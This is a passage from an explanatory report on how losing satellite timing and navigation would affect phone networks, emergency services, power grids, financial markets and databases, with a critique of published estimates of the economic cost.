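Home broadband over fibre or cable depends on satellite time much less. Internet routers store each packet briefly and send it on when the line is free, so two routers don't need to agree on the time. Older synchronous lines do need a matching frequency, but they run from the larger sites that have the best clocks. Of the specialists who answered O'Connor and colleagues' questions, 62% expected an outage to leave the wired network largely unaffected for 30 days. The operators' committee gave about the same period for cable networks.

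The wired network also uses far fewer satellite receivers than the wireless network. O'Connor and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 95% of the GPS receivers in telecom networks serve the wireless side.

A phone connected to home Wi-Fi could still make calls and send messages if the nearest mast failed. Wi-Fi would not help the more than 10 million American homes and businesses whose broadband comes from a 5G mast. Their connections run on the mobile network, mostly in its TDD bands, and would fail if it did.

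Computers use the time of day to check security certificates and to order their log entries, and the operators' committee warned that very long outages could disrupt both. But a certificate is usually valid for weeks or months, so a clock that is wrong by a few seconds rarely affects the check.

### Emergency calls and police radio

Phones often use GPS to tell emergency services where they are, so some callers would immediately become harder to find, even while their calls still went through. When the operators' committee wrote in 2008, American rules required operators that used GPS to locate callers to be accurate to 50 metres for about two thirds of calls and to 150 metres for 95%. Indoors, phones can often use nearby Wi-Fi instead, so the loss would matter most outdoors and in the countryside.

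The network can also estimate a phone's position by comparing when signals from several masts arrive. This fallback becomes less accurate during a satellite outage because the masts' clocks drift apart. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a 10 µs difference between two masts' clocks makes the comparison wrong by 3 km. Measuring the round trip to one mast avoids this problem, but gives the phone's distance without its direction. Emergency call handlers would have to ask more callers to describe where they were, which some callers can't do.

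Police and fire services often have their own radio systems. Many American systems use simulcast, in which several masts send the same speech on the same frequency at once. A radio between two masts receives both copies and can produce clear speech only if they arrive within some tens of microseconds of each other. As the masts' clocks drifted, speech would break up first where coverage overlaps. Operators could switch off some masts and accept gaps in coverage, and crews close to each other could talk directly from radio to radio.

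Losing satellite timing could disrupt emergency communications, as the GPS error of January 2016 did when it affected police and emergency equipment. FirstNet, the newer American network for emergency services, has its own 4G band. That band uses frequency-division duplexing (FDD) and should cope better with a loss of timing than a time-division (TDD) band would.

### When the satellite is the connection

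An attack in low Earth orbit could cut off people's phone or internet access even if satellite timing still worked. SpaceX said in December 2025 that Starlink had more than 9 million active customers. It had added the latest million in about seven weeks, so the number is probably much higher now. Some of these customers live in towns and could switch to cable or a mobile network, but a single customer can also be a ship, a school or a remote phone mast that serves a whole village.

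The effects would vary widely. Airline passengers would lose their Wi-Fi, but pilots over the ocean could still use long-range radio and geostationary satellites. Ships have to carry distress equipment, though some of it uses Iridium satellites, which are also in low orbit. A remote clinic might have no other link. Geostationary satellites could take over some traffic, but they have much less capacity than Starlink, and users would need different dishes.

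Soldiers in Ukraine rely on tens of thousands of Starlink terminals. On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front and that some missions went ahead without live video. He called for backup means of communication.

Starlink's engineering chief, Michael Nicolls, blamed the outage on a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. The satellites were undamaged. A fault in software that the whole network depends on can cut off users around the world, while losing a few of Starlink's thousands of satellites would do little harm.

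The operators' committee also noted that some satellite terminals would take longer to connect without GPS, because they use it to find their satellite. Starlink dishes normally use GPS too, but a setting lets them work out their position from Starlink's own signals, which is useful where someone is jamming GPS.

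## Would power grids and financial markets keep working?

If satellite time vanished, power grids would probably keep running and stock exchanges would probably keep trading. Both industries use satellite clocks mainly to measure and record events, whereas many phone masts need them to transmit at the right moment. The risk is higher where automatic equipment acts on the time before anyone can check it, and a false signal is more dangerous than a missing one in those cases.

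### What keeps a grid in step

The voltage on a power grid swings back and forth 60 times a second in North America and 50 times a second in Europe. All the large generators on a grid have to turn in step, and they keep each other in step through the wires that connect them. The power flowing from one point to another is roughly

*P* = (*V₁V₂*/*X*) × sin *δ*

where *V₁* and *V₂* are the voltages at the two points, *X* is the line's opposition to alternating current, and *δ* is the angle by which the first voltage runs ahead of the second. If a generator speeds up a little, *δ* grows and the generator has to deliver more power, which slows it down. If it falls behind, its load drops and it speeds up again. This works up to an angle of about 90 degrees, beyond which the generator slips out of step.

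When customers use more power than the power stations supply, all the generators slow down together. Without using a satellite, a governor at each station measures the speed of its own turbine and lets in more steam or water.

Solar panels and batteries have no spinning generator. They feed the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, and most inverters match the timing of the local voltage. Ordinary protection also relies on local measurements. A relay at one end of a line measures the current and voltage there and opens a circuit breaker if it detects a short circuit.

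### Where satellite time comes in

| Use | What the clock does | What happens if the clock is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PMUs | Lets a control centre compare voltage angles across a grid | The angles become misleading |
| Fault location | Times the arrival of a pulse at both ends of a line | Crews have to search a longer stretch |
| Event records | Puts records from many sites in order | Investigations take longer |
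| Some line protection | Matches current readings from both ends of a line | A relay may disconnect a healthy line |
| Digital substations | Matches readings from devices inside one substation | Breakers may open wrongly, unless the devices share a local clock |

Operators traditionally monitor a grid with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings every few seconds but not all at the same instant. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) typically sends 30 to 120 readings a second and stamps each with satellite time. North America had about 1,800 PMUs in May 2017, according to NIST.

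A clock error of *τ* seconds shifts a PMU's measured angle by 360 × *f* × *τ* degrees, where *f* is the grid's frequency. At 60 Hz, the PMU limit of 26.5 µs corresponds to 0.57 degrees, and the 13 µs GPS error of January 2016 to about half that. If an arrow represents the voltage, turning it 0.57 degrees moves its tip by 1% of its length.

Errors of this size matter because the angles can be small. If the voltages at the two ends of a line are 10 degrees apart, an extra 0.57 degrees makes the power flow look nearly 6% higher than it is.

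Fault location is more sensitive. If the pulses from a fault travel at speed *v* along a line of length *L* and reach ends A and B at times *t*(A) and *t*(B), the distance from A to the fault is

½ × (*L* + *v* × (*t*(A) − *t*(B)))

Each microsecond of disagreement between the two clocks shifts the estimated fault location by about 150 metres, so an error of 100 µs could send a repair crew to a spot 15 km from the fault. But Dagle (2023) notes in *Electric Power Applications Enabled by Wide-Area Synchronized Time* that these systems synchronise the two ends over a dedicated fibre. The clocks then need to agree only with each other, so they don't need satellites.

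Some relays compare the current entering a line with the current leaving it, and treat any difference as a fault. If their clocks differ by a thousandth of a second at 60 Hz, the two readings are 21.6 degrees out of step. A healthy line then appears to lose 2 × sin(10.8°), or 37%, of its current, and the relay may disconnect the line. Many of these relays avoid the problem by measuring the delay on their own communication link.

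### Why engineers expect no widespread failure

NERC's *Extended loss of GPS Impact on Reliability* (2016) concluded that a long loss of GPS would make some work less efficient but would not affect the reliability of the high-voltage grid. Traditional protection doesn't use GPS, and control rooms without phasor measurement units (PMUs) could go back to SCADA readings, which are less accurate but still dependable. The assessment was preliminary, and it was probably written before 2016, because it describes North America's first thousand networked PMUs as still to come. It also warned that the grid could become vulnerable if future designs relied heavily on GPS.

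The 23 grid specialists whom O'Connor and colleagues interviewed all expected a 30-day loss of every satellite navigation system to have little effect on the grid, because no generator or power line would stop working.

To estimate the harm, the team assumed the country would temporarily lose the benefits of PMUs, which prevent about 1.75% of routine power cuts and shorten the rest by about 1.5%. Over 30 days, customers would spend an extra 1.6 million hours without power, about 3% more than usual. That averages about 40 seconds for each of the roughly 150 million electricity customers in the United States.

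The study also cites an estimate that PMUs could reduce the frequency of blackouts as large as the one in 2003 from once every 20 years to once every 30. On that estimate, losing PMUs for a month would raise the chance of such a blackout during that month from about 0.27% to 0.41%. The real increase is probably smaller, because part of the benefit comes from what engineers have learned from years of PMU data, which they would still know.

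Losing satellite timing would do more harm to blackout investigations. The blackout of August 2003 began with ordinary line failures in Ohio and cut power to more than 50 million people. Bad timing didn't cause it, but investigators had to piece together thousands of records from clocks that disagreed. After a 2011 blackout in San Diego, specialists told O'Connor and colleagues that PMU data had cut the analysis to two hours. NASPI's *Response to the NIST Request for Information* (2020) says that without precise time, reconstructing a major event might take months instead of days.

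NASPI also said an extended loss of GPS would threaten some aspects of running the American grid in real time, because some control rooms now use PMU readings. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 interviews, in which every specialist said PMUs played no part in real-time operations. NERC's older paper had already mentioned automatic controls based on PMUs in parts of North America, so the interviewees were probably describing most of the grid and overlooking exceptions.

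It is also unclear how long PMUs would stay accurate without satellite timing. O'Connor and colleagues report that PMUs have several days of holdover. According to NASPI, a crystal oscillator drifts by a millisecond in about four hours. That is accurate enough for event recorders, which are allowed an error of two milliseconds, but a clock drifting steadily at that rate would exceed the PMU limit of 26.5 µs in about six minutes.

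The official view had changed little by 2023. Dagle, an engineer at a US government laboratory, did not expect a long loss of satellite time to cause a major grid failure, but he warned that protection and control systems increasingly relied on precise time.

### Faster grids and automatic control

Replacing large spinning generators with inverters makes a grid react faster when something goes wrong. The spinning machines store energy, which supplies the shortfall for a few seconds when a power station fails. If a grid loses a fraction *p* of its supply, its frequency starts to fall at a rate of

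*f* × *p* / (2*H*)

where *H* is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could replace the generators' full output. Suppose a 60 Hz grid loses 5% of its supply. With *H* at 5 seconds, the frequency falls by half a hertz in 1.7 seconds if nothing responds. With *H* at 2 seconds, it takes 0.7 seconds. A fall of that size is enough for some grids to start disconnecting customers automatically.

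Fast inverters and batteries can make up for the lost spinning mass and can respond to local measurements without satellite time. But control room operators can't intervene in under a second, so engineers have good reason to automate more of the response. Some schemes Dagle lists use phasor measurement units (PMUs) to damp power swings, split a failing grid into islands or disconnect generators before a fault spreads.

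Mexico already had such a scheme when NERC wrote its paper. PMUs at the two ends of the transmission link between the Angostura and Chicoasén hydroelectric sites compare voltage angles. The angle stays below 7 degrees in normal operation or with one of the two main lines out of service. If both lines fail, it jumps to 14 degrees, which could make the generators unstable. The scheme therefore disconnects generators when the angle passes 10 degrees.

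If satellite time disappeared, operators could switch such a scheme off or let it use a backup clock. They would lose some protection and might have to send less power along the line. According to NIST, doubts about GPS have discouraged operators from fully automating the grid. This is one reason losing GPS would still do little damage.

*Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* (2026) argues that the grid mainly needs a backup that is always available at thousands of sites, rather than one that is extraordinarily precise, so it rejects quantum clocks as a solution for the whole grid. Utilities can already buy systems that combine a caesium clock with time sent over fibre, but these have weaknesses too. Research reviewed in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) found that an attacker who delays network messages can shift the clocks that depend on them without the timing protocol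 detecting it.

### What false time can do

*Going Up Against Time* describes a test in which Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler put two PMUs in the same room and sent one of them a false GPS signal, so any growing difference between their angles had to come from the clock. The error passed the 1% limit about 11 minutes after the test began, reached 10 degrees within 15 minutes, and had passed 70 degrees by the end.

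An error of 10 degrees could make a scheme like the Mexican one disconnect generators for no reason. Shepard and colleagues argued that this might set off a wider blackout if the grid was already under strain. They didn't test a working grid, however, and the results date from 2012. Manufacturers have since introduced receivers that detect many false signals.

After the false signal stopped, the receiver lost its GPS signal and showed an alarm on its front panel, but it kept sending the time to the PMU as normal. The fault lasted about half an hour. Someone in a distant control room would have seen a large change in angle but no warning about the clock.

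A more recent study, *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (Provan and Zhu, 2026), examines a generator that has separated from the main grid and has to stay in step with it so that operators can reconnect it at any moment. Provan and Zhu calculate that on a 50 Hz grid, a difference of 0.56 milliseconds between the clocks of two phasor measurement units (PMUs) could hold the generator 10 degrees out of step while the controller showed it perfectly in step. Closing the breaker to reconnect the generator in that state could damage equipment.

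This result comes from a mathematical model, and few generators run this way. Provan and Zhu also found that operators can catch such an attack by checking the clocks regularly against an independent source. Combining the evidence from all the monitors, instead of checking each one separately, made the safe interval between checks up to 8.4 times as long.

Operators can also check angle readings against power flow, because a real change in angle also changes the flow. If a PMU shows that an angle has doubled but meters on the line show the same power as before, a clock error is the more likely explanation. A person can notice the mismatch within minutes, but an automatic scheme that acts in a tenth of a second can detect it only if its designers built in the comparison.

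### Losing the time during an attack

The reassuring studies assume that the rest of the grid is working normally. In a war, an enemy that attacked satellites might also bomb substations or break into control systems, and operators would then need the information that satellite time provides.

If missiles cut several power lines at once while GPS was down, local relays would still isolate the damage and SCADA would show which breakers had opened. But operators would see fast power swings less clearly and might take longer to find faults between substations. Repair crews would lose satellite navigation and, within hours or days, perhaps their mobile phones. O'Connor and colleagues found that power cuts would last longer if a storm struck during a GPS outage. The same would be true of an attack.

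If the grid split into islands, operators could still reconnect them. Equipment at the connecting breaker measures the voltages on both sides and allows the breaker to close only when they match. Phasor measurement units make it easier to prepare for the reconnection remotely.

Losing satellite timing could also make it hard to tell sabotage from accidents. Investigators need to know whether a breaker opened before or after a fault. If clocks disagree by more than the time between the two events, the recorded order can be wrong. Operators might then restore power through equipment that an intruder still controls.

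Slides that Caverly prepared in 2011 describe a worse possibility, in which a severe solar storm causes electric currents in the ground that trip power lines, while the loss of GPS timing corrupts the operators' picture of the grid and they lose control of it. This is a planning scenario, not a forecast, and it would be most plausible if the control room relied on PMU data without checking it against SCADA.

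If SCADA failed as well, operators would have to rely almost entirely on people at substations. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and crews restored it within hours by switching equipment by hand. Doing the same across a whole country without working phones would be much harder. Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski (2018) argued in *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* that modifications could keep a grid moderately prepared for a total loss of communications, at extra cost.

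Losing satellite time would therefore make an attack on the grid harder for operators to manage, but the attack itself would have to cause most of the damage.

### What financial timestamps are for

Timestamps let regulators check that brokers and exchanges treat customers fairly. Suppose a small investor orders 100 shares and a hedge fund orders a million of the same shares a moment later. If a broker or exchange fills the hedge fund's order first, that purchase pushes up the price and the small investor pays more. Regulators can prove this only if the records show which order came first.

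An exchange can match buyers with sellers without accurate time, because its computers can handle orders in the sequence they arrive. But a regulator needs accurate time to compare records from different firms. American rules allow clocks used for automated orders to be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, so two firms' clocks can differ by 100 milliseconds. If two events happen closer together than that, the regulator can't tell from the records which came first.

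American rules on clock accuracy have become stricter as trading has become faster. They allowed clocks to be off by three seconds in 1998 and one second in 2008. The current limit for automated orders dates from 2017, but the one-second limit still applies to orders that people enter by hand.

The EU's much tighter clock limits for automated trading, down to 100 µs for the fastest, took effect in January 2018. The new clock rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) replaced the old ones on 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*.

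### Thirty days on atomic clocks

Most exchanges and large trading firms have their own rubidium or caesium clocks. O'Connor and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists, mostly from exchanges and trading firms, and all of them said these clocks would be good enough for a 30-day outage.

Some of the largest exchanges use atomic clocks that NIST keeps in line with its own. NIST and the exchange each compare their clock with the same GPS satellite at the same moment. If *A* and *B* are the times on their two clocks and *S* is the satellite's time, then

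(*A* − *S*) − (*B* − *S*) = *A* − *B*

The satellite's error cancels out, so a faulty satellite clock does little harm. The method needs a satellite, but the exchange's atomic clock would keep running if the signal disappeared. Britain's national laboratory avoids satellites by sending time to financial firms over fibre.

The 30-day claim is easy to believe for caesium, since even a clock that gains 0.1 µs a day would be only 3 µs out after a month. The claim is less certain for rubidium. The rubidium clock that Lombardi tested was 5 µs out after 110 hours, and if its error kept growing with the square of time, it would pass 100 µs after about 20 days. The computers that timestamp the trades can add up to about 50 µs of error, which would shorten that to about two weeks.

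So a European firm with only a rubidium clock might break a 100-microsecond limit before the month was over, while an American firm would stay within a 50-millisecond limit for more than a year. Trading would not have to stop if firms broke these limits. Most of the specialists expected regulators to relax them temporarily, because closing a market would do more harm than slightly inaccurate records.

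High-frequency traders might leave the market sooner, because their programs are designed to stop when they detect irregular timestamps. These traders account for at least half of US share trading. If many left at once, the market would stay open, but other investors would find fewer buyers and sellers and might get worse prices.

### Where trading and payments are weaker

Bad timing in a phone network soon becomes obvious because calls drop. But NIST points out that an exchange with wrong clocks could keep trading normally while its records became useless as evidence, and that investors might lose money to fraud without ever finding out. Financial firms told O'Connor and colleagues that they worried more about false signals than about a visible outage.

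Smaller trading firms often rely on a single GPS antenna and receiver for the time. Some would have to stop trading when the signal disappeared, although the specialists thought most would be back within a day or so. They could, for example, get the time over the internet from NIST, whose servers don't depend on GPS and are usually accurate to within 0.5 to 10 milliseconds. That easily meets the American limit for automated orders but not a limit of 100 microseconds.

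Card payments depend more on communications than on clocks. A terminal sends a short request to the customer's bank and waits for an answer, which works even if the terminal's clock is a few seconds off. Supermarkets mostly use fixed lines, while taxis, market stalls and delivery drivers often use the mobile network. Payment requests are small enough that they could get through on a slow connection, so these mobile terminals would probably keep working on a network too slow for video, but they would fail when the local mobile network did.

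Many people in China and India pay for everyday purchases by scanning a code with a phone. These payments are more exposed to network outages because the customer's phone usually needs a connection as well. Some terminals can approve small card payments offline and send the details later, but the shop or bank then risks not getting the money.

Payment systems can fail when the telecom networks they rely on go down. In July 2022, a faulty update brought down the network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies, and the Interac debit card system stopped working nationwide for about a day. Many shops could accept only cash or credit cards.

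### Data centres and databases

One antenna can supply the time for an entire data centre. In an example that NIST calls hypothetical but not uncommon, one GPS clock feeds ten time servers, each of which feeds a thousand computers. If the GPS clock fails, all 10,000 computers eventually drift, including many whose owners don't know they rely on GPS.

Losing satellite timing would be a small problem for most computer systems, since websites and email work well with clocks that are a second out. O'Connor and colleagues heard that banks would find it harder, because they need to put logs from thousands of servers around the world in order. The remedy is to make every server follow one clock, even if that clock is slightly wrong.

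A data centre can also buy a backup time signal from STL, a commercial service broadcast from the 66 Iridium satellites. The signal is accurate to half a microsecond and strong enough to use indoors. STL doesn't depend on GPS, but its satellites fly at about 780 km, close to where Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided. A war that spread debris through low Earth orbit could destroy this backup.

Distributed databases need more care because they keep copies of the same data in several places, and some use clocks to decide which change came last. Google's Spanner database accounts for clock error by treating the time as a range, such as 3 milliseconds either side of the clock's reading.

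1. When a transaction is ready, Spanner stamps it with the latest time in the range.
2. It then waits until even the earliest possible time has passed that stamp, which takes about 6 milliseconds.
3. Only then does it show the result to anyone, so a transaction that starts afterwards always gets a later stamp.

Google's data centres have atomic clocks as well as GPS receivers. If the satellites vanished and those clocks drifted by 1 part in a billion, which is poor for an atomic clock, they would be 2.6 milliseconds out after 30 days. The database's wait would grow from 6 to about 11 milliseconds, making it slightly slower, but it would still put everything in the right order.

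In the database CockroachDB, a server shuts down by default if its clock differs from most of the others by about 0.4 seconds. Two servers with ordinary quartz clocks, drifting apart at 20 parts in a million, would reach that difference in under six hours if nothing corrected them. Synchronizing the servers to a shared local clock would prevent this. Many databases avoid the problem by having one server number all the changes, which doesn't require a clock.

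False time is harder to handle because computers may accept it. In November 2012, two internet time servers at the US Naval Observatory gave out the year 2000 for less than an hour, which disrupted logins on some networks that set their clocks by them.

The worst effects could be in databases that keep whichever change has the latest timestamp. Suppose one server's clock is three seconds fast. A customer updates a delivery address through that server, makes a typo, and corrects it two seconds later through another server whose clock is right. The correction has the earlier timestamp, so the database discards it and keeps the typo. Fixing the clock afterwards doesn't restore the correction.

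## What would losing satellites cost people?

Nobody has lived through the loss of every navigation satellite, so all estimates of its cost depend on guesses about how well people would cope. The two most detailed estimates differ widely relative to the size of each economy. O'Connor and colleagues (2019), in a study for NIST, estimated that the United States would lose $30.3 billion over 30 days, or about $1 billion a day. Flytkjær and Sabri (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, estimated that Britain would lose £7.6 billion over seven days, or about £1.1 billion a day, although its economy is less than a seventh the size of America's.

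That is about 2% of a normal day's output in the United States and 18% in Britain. Much of the British estimate is the value of people's time and safety, which GDP doesn't measure, so British output would fall by less than 18%.

### What each study counts

Both teams assume that GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou all stop at once, while everything else keeps working, including the backups.

O'Connor's team originally set out to measure how much GPS had benefited American business since the 1980s, so they chose industries that need its precision. They added the outage estimate later. It mostly leaves out industries that could have managed with older technology, even if they now use GPS and would suffer without it, so the team describes the total as an underestimate. For delivery vans and other company vehicles, they counted a month's lost savings on wages, fuel and repairs, but not the harm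 to businesses whose deliveries fail.

Flytkjær and Sabri, of the consultancy London Economics, tried to estimate what the outage would cost the whole UK. They were updating the firm's *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017), which covered a five-day outage. GeoConnexion's *Loss of GNSS services could cost UK 1xbn daily says new report* puts the loss in that earlier study at £5.2 billion, made up of £1.7 billion in lost output and £3.5 billion in lost benefits such as saved time and greater safety.

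The table divides each study's losses by the length of its outage.

| Sector | Britain, £ million a day (7 days) | United States, $ million a day (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | 505 | Not counted |
| Roads | 237 | 138, company vehicles only |
| Ships, ports and fishing | 214 | 347 |
| Surveying | 75 | 11 |
| Farming | 32 | 504 in planting season, otherwise none |
| Railways | 20 | Not counted |
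| Mobile networks | 0 | 327 |
| Location services on phones | 0.2 | 95 |
| Oil, gas and mining | Not counted | 82 |
| Everything else | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 1,092 | 1,010, or 1,514 in planting season |

Emergency services, shipping and roads make up 87.6% of the British total. The zero for mobile networks comes from assuming that networks able to last five days could also last seven. That looks too optimistic for fast mobile data, which could start to fail within hours or days.

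### Why a sudden loss costs more than the service is worth

Flytkjær and Sabri value the benefits of satellite navigation to Britain at £13.6 billion a year, or about £260 million a week. They estimate that losing it for a week would cost 29 times the weekly benefit.

The estimate of benefits compares today's world with one that never had satellite navigation and built the best possible alternative, while the outage estimate compares it with one where people have to use whatever is at hand. A country that had never had GPS would have kept its paper maps, radio beacons and trained navigators.

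Farming shows how the estimated loss from an outage can exceed the normal benefit of satellite guidance, and how weak some of the assumptions behind the estimate are. Guidance lets a tractor driver overlap neighbouring strips by 4 cm instead of 30 cm, which helps to save about £10 million a week. Flytkjær and Sabri reasonably double that to £20 million for an outage, because drivers used to guidance would steer worse than those who never had it. They then add £159 million by assuming that a one-week outage would cut the whole season's cereal yield by 13%. That could happen only if the outage came at a critical time, and in most weeks the loss would be much smaller.

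The largest item, £3.5 billion for emergency services, rests mostly on two assumptions. One is that 3% of emergency calls, about 19,000 in the week, would go unanswered because operators would spend longer asking callers where they are. Flytkjær and Sabri value each unanswered call at about £76,000, the cost of an average road accident, for a total of £1.5 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because about half of all emergency calls are for the police, many involve no injury, and a caller who gets no answer will usually try again.

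The other assumption is that police and fire crews would arrive two minutes later and ambulances four minutes later. These delays add £1.7 billion, or about £5,100 for each of 340,000 responses. Control rooms would have to follow their vehicles by radio and paper map, so some delay is likely. But the value put on each minute of delay comes from a Swedish study of fire and rescue services, and a minute matters more in a house fire than in most police work. Halving both items would cut the national total by a fifth.

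Flytkjær and Sabri assume that road journeys would take 60% longer in London on the first day, 30% longer in other English towns and cities, and 20% longer in the countryside. Lost drivers would slow down, miss turnings and stop to read maps, which would also hold up people who know the way. The argument that journeys would take longer is convincing, but the percentages are guesses. The delays might be smaller because phones can still find their rough position from Wi-Fi and phone masts, and many drivers make the same trip every day.

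Automated container cranes at the ports would shut down within minutes, and most other cargo handling would slow by 70%. Clearing the queue of ships would take another week, as it did after a ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. More than half of the £1.5 billion maritime loss would fall on factories waiting for parts.

Some of these figures count delayed goods as lost. Flytkjær and Sabri estimate a loss of up to £334 million from a one-day jamming attack on the port of Dover, which is the full value of the goods that pass through in a day. They also estimate that more than 850 lorries would wait in a queue over 10 km long. Most of the goods would still arrive a day or two later.

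### Scaling Britain up to America

At the 2019 exchange rate, the British loss is about $1.4 billion a day. The United States has five times as many people and an economy 7.5 times as large, so its loss would be $7 billion a day if scaled by population or $10.5 billion if scaled by the size of the economy. These figures are roughly seven and ten times what O'Connor's team found.

About two thirds of the scaled figure comes from emergency services and roads. Excluding those two lowers it to between $2.2 billion and $3.4 billion a day, and ports account for most of the remaining gap. Scaling by GDP exaggerates the port losses because Britain receives about 95% of its imports by sea, while the United States also trades overland with Canada and Mexico.

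Two careful teams reached very different estimates of the losses to surveying. The estimated daily loss in Britain is nearly nine times that in America, although Britain has a fifth of the people. No difference between the two countries could explain a gap that large, so at least one of the estimates must be badly wrong.

A middle estimate could add half of Britain's losses on emergency services and roads, scaled to the American population, to the American total. That gives a little over $3 billion a day. The choice of half is arbitrary, but the result shows that $1 billion is too low if slow ambulances and traffic jams count as costs, and that $10 billion is right only if every British assumption holds in America.

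### How much has dependence grown?

An informal estimate puts the American loss at $4 billion to $10 billion a day in 2026. This is double the range for 2021, $2 billion to $5 billion a day, which is a compromise between the two studies. The doubling is because the economy's use of satellite navigation may have doubled since then.

The starting range is reasonable, but the case for doubling it is weak. Flytkjær and Sabri found that the yearly benefits to Britain had risen by 102% since the 2017 study, while the loss per day of outage had risen by only 6%. Wider use added £1,174 million to the cost of an outage, but better backups cut it by £1,171 million. Smartphones contributed to both changes, because they brought satellite navigation to more drivers and work better without a signal than older dashboard devices.

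The American economy has grown by about a third in cash terms since 2021. If losses have grown at the same rate, they would be about $3 billion to $7 billion a day in 2026. Self-driving taxis, delivery drones and 5G could push them higher.

The same informal estimate compares losing GPS with Covid-19, which cost the United States at least $5 billion a day in its first year, or $1.8 trillion in all. The daily costs are similar, but a month without satellites would cost $150 billion at that rate, a twelfth of Covid's first-year cost. A third of the Covid figure is the value placed on 750,000 early deaths, and nobody has made a comparable estimate of deaths from losing GPS.

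Parolini puts the American loss much higher, at $10 billion to $20 billion a day, based on the week in February 2021 when Texas lost an estimated $195 billion to a power failure. The comparison is poor because the Texas blackout left homes without heat and light in freezing weather, whereas grid engineers expect the power to stay on without GPS. Parolini also expects stock exchanges to suspend trading, which contradicts what exchanges say about their atomic clocks.

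As Parolini notes, 14 of the 16 sectors the US government considers critical use GPS, but a sector can use GPS every day and still work without it. Airliners, for example, have several other ways to navigate, so Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that a week without GPS would cost British aviation only £4 million.

### Why daily costs don't multiply

The cost of an outage changes from day to day, and not in the same direction everywhere. Flytkjær and Sabri assume that extra travel time on English roads shrinks by 15% a day as drivers adapt. If that continued, the total delay, measured in multiples of the first day's, would be

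1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + … = 1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7

The first week accounts for 4.5 of that 6.7, so a 30-day outage would cause less than 1.5 times as much delay as a seven-day one. Multiplying the weekly figure by 30/7 would wrongly give 4.3 times as much.

Phone networks lose more with each day of an outage because their clocks drift further apart. In the average forecast from O'Connor's interviews, the daily loss to American mobile service rises from about $40 million on the first day to $430 million on the thirtieth. Farming losses add $15.1 billion to the American total if the outage comes in April or May, but almost nothing if it comes in winter.

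Multiplying the daily loss by the length of an outage is least accurate for outages that last years, because people would adapt. Drivers would learn routes, ports would refit their cranes, and phone companies would buy better clocks. At £1.1 billion a day, Britain would lose about £400 billion a year, but once the best alternatives were in place, the yearly loss should fall towards the £13.6 billion that Flytkjær and Sabri give as the value of having satellite navigation at all.

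Those two figures differ by a factor of nearly 30, and neither study shows how quickly a country would get from one to the other. The country would also have to pay for the alternatives. Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that having suitable backups already in place could cut the cost of a seven-day outage by almost half. They did not count STL, the time signal from Iridium satellites, as a backup because they concluded that it depended on GNSS, but other descriptions of the service conflict with that conclusion.

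### How many people would die?

Neither study estimates how many people would die. Flytkjær and Sabri convert ambulance delays directly into a cost in pounds. O'Connor's team includes the safety of recreational boaters in its estimate of maritime losses but leaves out emergency care on land. There seems to be no published estimate of total deaths for any country.

The greatest danger is probably to people who need an ambulance within minutes. As a rough illustration, British ambulance crews try to revive about 30,000 people a year whose hearts have stopped, and fewer than one in ten, about 50 a week, survive. If each minute of delay cuts the chance of survival by a tenth, a four-minute delay would kill about a third of those who now survive, or some 17 people a week. This estimate covers only one kind of emergency, and it assumes that the four-minute delay is right and applies to the most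 urgent calls, which control rooms would presumably put first.

Deaths from unanswered calls are harder to estimate. Nearly half of the 19,000 calls would be for an ambulance, but nobody knows how many of those callers would be in mortal danger, or how many would get through on a second attempt.

Losing GPS would only partly impair rescue at sea. Distress beacons can send a GPS position, but rescuers can also locate a beacon from the way its radio frequency shifts as a satellite passes over. In 2018, beacons helped to save 38 people at sea in British waters or on British vessels. Flytkjær and Sabri attribute a quarter of that benefit to satellite navigation, or about one life every five or six weeks.

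Food would become less varied before it became scarce. Britain imports about 45% of its food, including about £436 million a week of fresh produce, meat, fish and dairy that could spoil. A lorry that misses its 30- to 60-minute ferry slot may have to wait a full day, which matters for perishable food such as strawberries but not for flour. Most of the £436 million of food would probably still reach the shops.

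If, as Flytkjær and Sabri assume, a fifth of fishing boats stayed in port and the others caught a tenth less, crews would lose about 28% of a week's catch, or £5.3 million. The shops and restaurants that sell the fish would lose another £2.6 million. These estimates may be too high, because crews with a yearly quota could catch the missing fish later. Neither study suggests that a rich country would go hungry within a month.

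### The satellites these studies leave out

All of these estimates concern navigation satellites. A debris cascade or a nuclear explosion in low orbit would destroy different satellites, so the GPS figures are almost no help in estimating what that would cost.

Satellite communications are the best covered. London Economics' *The Economic impact of a loss of satellite communications*, a study for the European Space Agency, estimates that a seven-day loss would cost the agency's member states and Canada €10.2 billion, and possibly as much as €20 billion. The estimate covers shipping, aviation, consumers, energy and payments. Because it is spread over more than 20 countries, the cost per person is far lower than in Flytkjær and Sabri's figure for navigation. Adding the two figures would count some losses twice, such as delays to a ship that lost both services.

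Flytkjær and Sabri put the cost to weather forecasting at £2.1 million a week, but that covers only the loss of navigation signals. Forecasters use these signals because air bends and slows them. Losing the weather satellites themselves would do much more harm. Satellites in low orbit supply a large share of the measurements that global forecasts start from, while those in GEO track storms as they develop. If debris destroyed those in low orbit, forecasters could still see a hurricane approaching but would predict its path less accurately.

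How many lives a forecast saves depends on whether warnings reach people and whether they have somewhere to shelter. In 1970 weather satellites detected a cyclone approaching what is now Bangladesh, but it killed at least 300,000 people because the warnings didn't reach most of those in danger. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed a few thousand there in 2007, after the country had built shelters and organized volunteers to spread warnings. The shelters save people only if they are warned in time to reach them. None of the cost studies here estimates how many people would die without weather satellites.

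Satellite images also show rescuers which roads and villages a flood has cut off. Aircraft and drones can replace some of these images, but they take longer to cover a whole region and may not be able to fly in a war.

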